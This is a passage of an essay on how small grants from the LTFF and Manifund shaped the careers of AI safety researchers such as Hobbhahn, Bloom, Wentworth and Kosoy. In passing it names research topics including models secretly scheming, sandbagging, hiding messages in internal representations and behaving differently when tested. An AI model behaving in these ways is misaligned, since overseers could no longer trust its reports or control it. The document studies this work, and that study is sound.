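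In May 2023 he and seven others launched Apollo Research. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Open Philanthropy and SFF had already provided $2 million when three Manifund regrantors, Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch, added $335,000 between August and December. Manifund acknowledges that the earlier funding makes its grant less exciting than some of its others, but says the grant was still a significant part of Apollo's early money.

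Apollo has since grown to around forty people. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic let it test models before release. Foresight Institute's profile of Marius Hobbhahn lists system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) that include Apollo's results, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Hobbhahn is the chief executive and also leads the team that runs these evaluations, so he still directs research.

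In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the charity that had housed it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It planned to spend more on research and to set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Manifund estimated that Apollo had raised about $20 million from investors in 2026 and inferred a roughly tenfold return on the regrants. This calculation has the same problem as the one for Timaeus. A bigger problem is that Apollo already had $2 million before it received the regrants.

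If a small grant changed Hobbhahn's path, it was more likely one of the two the LTFF made him in 2022, when he had no organisation. Almost nothing about those two grants is public.

### Joseph Bloom

In February 2023, the LTFF gave Bloom $50,000 for six months of research on decision transformers. He had a degree in computational biology and statistics and had completed the ARENA course. Thomas Larsen, who recommended the grant, particularly liked that Bloom had found directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent its preferences. Larsen saw this as a first step towards "retargeting the search", Wentworth's proposal to find the part of an AI system that holds its goal and replace the goal with a better one.

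In July, shortly before the stipend was due to end, Bloom raised $25,000 through Manifund in regrants from Abramovitch and Austin Chen, a founder of Manifund. This paid for another six months at about half the LTFF's rate. The LTFF was short of money at the time, so a second funder was especially valuable.

During this second period Bloom moved to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Manifund says the grant helped him release SAE Lens, a software library for this work, and collaborate with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. He also worked with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, which received its first $2,500 from Manifund at about the same time. Neel Nanda later mentored him in MATS, and Bloom mentored researchers in another programme, LASR.

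Joseph Bloom cofounded Decode Research, which builds tools for safety researchers, and by 2026 he was head of model transparency at UK AISI. He says the work concerns oversight, including how to audit AI models and detect scheming. According to AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job notice, his team studies why oversight is getting harder, for instance because models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. The team also recently studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* profile.

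The LTFF funded other people who worked on sparse autoencoders without institutional jobs. It gave Hoagy Cunningham $20,000 in October 2022 to study how to stop AI systems hiding messages in their internal representations. He became the first author of a paper showing that sparse autoencoders can find highly interpretable features in language models. Logan Smith, another LTFF grantee, also worked on the paper.

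Anthropic published similar research at around the same time. Zhang, writing with colleagues, said he believed Anthropic later hired some of the LTFF's grantees to continue this kind of work. He counted sparse autoencoders among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, but a senior figure in the field who read his draft strongly disagreed. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only Anthropic had produced enough evidence to justify further research. Zhang found the argument plausible but said he lacked the expertise to judge. Informed people can therefore disagree about how important the results of the same grants were, even when they can read the papers.

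### Jessica Rumbelow and Jeffrey Ladish

During MATS, Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings of text, including some Reddit usernames, that made language models behave strangely. Anyone could type one of these strings into a model and see the effect. Matthew Gray, who evaluated Rumbelow's application to the LTFF, thought the finding showed one of the main benefits of interpretability research, which is that other people can easily check it.

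The fund gave her $195,000 in March 2023 as one year of seed funding for Leap Laboratories. She wanted to build interpretability software that would work on AI models of any design, and Gray thought the direction of AI development made such methods necessary. The LTFF hasn't published an assessment of what the company did with the money.

Ladish had more professional experience when he applied. He had worked on information security at several organisations, including Anthropic, and knew people at AI companies and think tanks. The LTFF approved $98,000 for six months of his stipend and the costs of starting Palisade Research, but hadn't yet paid the grant when it published its report in 2023. Caleb Parikh was particularly excited about Palisade's plan to demonstrate how AI could be used in cyberattacks, because he expected the public and officials to find demonstrations persuasive.

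Palisade still had staff in 2026. Manifund's list of possible regrantors includes Dave Kasten, who works on policy at Palisade, and Dmitrii Volkov, who was previously its research lead. Volkov's role shows that someone who founds an organisation doesn't necessarily lead its research. A founder may spend most of the day raising money, hiring or talking to officials while somebody else directs the research. Such a founder may do just as much good, but a funder who wants to know whether its grants produce research leads should count founders and research leads separately.

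### John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy

Wentworth had published many posts on the Alignment Forum when the LTFF gave him $35,000 in 2021. He wanted to test his natural abstraction hypothesis, that the concepts people use match real features of the world so well that a trained AI system would probably learn similar ones. If so, it should be easier to find human concepts inside an AI system and to build on them. Hubinger was excited by the idea, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were also very positive about Wentworth's work.

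Later that year Wentworth asked for $50,000 to spend six months on general research. Hubinger thought Wentworth had enough experience for such an open-ended grant. The fund worried that some of the work might fall outside what a charity could support, so it recommended the grant to a private donor, as EA Funds explained in its December 2021 report. In September 2022 the LTFF gave Wentworth $180,000 for another year, which brought his total to $265,000 in about a year and a half.

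Wentworth also influenced grants to other people. The LTFF paid Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with him. Habryka knew little about Eziz but considered Wentworth's research some of the most promising in alignment and wanted more people to work on it. The fund also gave two people $26,342 to study modularity as part of Selection Theorems, another of Wentworth's research programmes. Wentworth mentored researchers in MATS, and his references helped others get funding.

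Kosoy's grants have been steadier. The LTFF gave her about $100,000 in late 2020 and another $100,000 in April 2023, when MIRI shared the cost. Habryka, relying largely on other people's judgement, classed her research as "deconfusion", meaning he expected it to expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works and so help others choose between approaches.

Her ideas have also drawn in newcomers. In July 2022 the LTFF gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before starting MATS. Kosoy helped develop this theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty. The grant is small, and is evidence only that someone wanted to learn the theory and a fund manager thought this worthwhile.

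A funder that counted only the teams its grantees went on to lead would undervalue both of them. But their influence is harder to assess than a leadership post, because much of the evidence comes from the same small group of people who award the grants. For example, when a fund pays someone to work on Wentworth's ideas, that adds little evidence that the ideas are good, because the fund's managers had already shown they thought so by funding Wentworth.

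### What recurs in these careers

The table compares all eight. Its last column shows what Rumbelow, Ladish, Wentworth and Kosoy were doing when the LTFF supported them, and the positions the other four held in 2025 or 2026.

| Person | Support | Background | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | LTFF, $456,911 approved, 2019 to 2023 | PhD student with public work on impact measures | Google DeepMind scientist, joint leader of Team Shard |
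| Hoogland | Manifund, $143,200 to his group, 2023; then SFF, $500,000 | Physics, a start-up, MATS | Cofounder of Resolution |
| Hobbhahn | LTFF, $80,103, 2022; Manifund, $335,000 to Apollo, 2023 | Machine learning PhD, forecasting | Chief executive of Apollo Research |
| Bloom | LTFF, $50,000, and Manifund, $25,000, 2023 | Biology and statistics, ARENA | Head of model transparency, UK AISI |
| Rumbelow | LTFF, $195,000, 2023 | MATS research on language models | Founder of Leap Laboratories |
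| Ladish | LTFF, $98,000 approved, 2023 report | Information security | Founder of Palisade Research |
| Wentworth | LTFF, $215,000, and a private donor, $50,000, 2021 to 2022 | Many public posts on alignment | Independent researcher and mentor |
| Kosoy | LTFF, about $200,000, 2020 to 2023; MIRI paid half her stipend from 2023 | Mathematical alignment theory | Independent researcher |

Most of these researchers had made good work public before their first large grant. Turner, Wentworth and Bloom had written up research that a fund manager could read, and Rumbelow had a result that anyone could reproduce. This fits Nuño Sempere's finding that LTFF grantees with a record of similar work did better. Hoogland is a partial exception. He had helped organise a conference on singular learning theory and had some research experience, but Hubinger's private knowledge of him weighed heavily in the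 decision to fund him. The pattern is partly a result of funders looking for public work when they choose grantees, so many of the less successful grantees presumably had some too.

A mentoring programme helped several of them but wasn't necessary. Hoogland and Rumbelow went through MATS before their grants. Bloom took a course first and joined MATS after working independently for most of a year. Turner's first grant came three years before the LTFF's first grant to MATS, and he had the support of a PhD and then a fellowship. He and Wentworth became mentors in the programme. Hardly anyone in the table came to lead research after a long period alone.

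Turner and Wentworth started with small grants and received larger ones as they succeeded, and Hobbhahn roughly followed the same pattern. But Bloom's second grant was half the size of his first, and Kosoy's two were about equal. The write-ups of Rumbelow's and Ladish's grants list no earlier ones, and Hoogland's group started with $143,200. The difference is mostly due to what the money was for, since an organisation has costs from its first day while a researcher can begin with a few months' stipend.

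The size of a grant is a poor guide to its importance. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, gave the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 to spend five weeks studying AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", but he already had a doctorate and several years of relevant research experience.

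At least six of the eight had support from more than one source. It is hard to tell whether this helped them succeed, because successful people attract more funders. The second source clearly mattered to Bloom, whose first grant was about to end while the LTFF was short of money. Kosoy's funders shared the cost, so neither had to pay for two full years.

Turner and Bloom also became known for work their first grants did not fund. Turner moved from impact measures to steering vectors, and Bloom from decision transformers to sparse autoencoders. A fund that judged them only on their original plans would have missed much of what they achieved. These cases support Hubinger's preference for letting proven researchers follow their own ideas, although Bloom had a much shorter record than the people Hubinger had in mind.

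It also took some of them years to become leads. Hobbhahn launched Apollo 15 months after his first LTFF grant, but Turner took about three and a half years to gather a team. A funder who reviewed Turner or Bloom a year after the first grant would have found a promising researcher who wasn't leading anyone yet.

### The same few supporters

Hubinger mentored Hoogland, helped fund Apollo and Hoogland's group, and recommended Wentworth's first two grants. Abramovitch gave money to Hoogland's group, Apollo and Bloom. Wentworth and Kosoy, both LTFF grantees, endorsed Hoogland's research. Former grantees have also begun to choose new grantees. Hobbhahn became a Manifund regrantor in 2025, and in 2026 Manifund wanted to offer Hoogland and Bloom $50,000 each to give away.

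One explanation is that these people are unusually good at recognising talent, and Hubinger's record does look impressive. Another is that their support helps create the success that later seems to confirm their judgement. If SFF gave Timaeus more because Hubinger and Kidd had praised it, the size of SFF's grant isn't independent evidence that they were right. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the published careers don't show how much each contributes.

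Work that outsiders can test is better evidence than another grant. Researchers who have never met Bloom can use SAE Lens, and AI companies with their own safety teams include Apollo's results in their reports. Neither fact proves that the work will prevent a disaster, but friendly funders could more easily give another grant than bring about either one.

### How these names were chosen

All eight are here because they became prominent or because a funder wrote about them favourably. Manifund picked its best grants after asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank all its regrants with hindsight. Its six entries cover seven projects, including a newsletter about China and a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects, so the seven are about 3% of the projects.

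The 15 LTFF grants to these people described above total about $1.3 million, out of more than 820 grants worth nearly $35 million. These figures don't give a success rate, since other grantees also lead research and many did useful work of other kinds. But a pool this large would include some future research leaders even if the grants had no effect. If a fund supported 400 people, and 2% of them would have come to lead research without its help, it would still have eight research leaders among its grantees.

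Most of these eight had other options. Turner had a PhD place and then a fellowship. Hobbhahn had experience at an established research group, and Apollo had $2 million before Manifund's regrantors contributed. Ladish could presumably have found another security job. Timaeus would probably have started anyway, some months later. In these cases the grants may mainly have saved time or let people choose their own direction, which can be very valuable in a fast-moving field.

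Bloom's grants are perhaps the most likely to have changed a career, because Larsen advised him to apply for jobs at safety organisations but doubted that he would get one. The grants gave him a year to change subjects and build tools that other researchers wanted. He might have done this without the $75,000, but he had fewer obvious alternatives than most of the other grantees.
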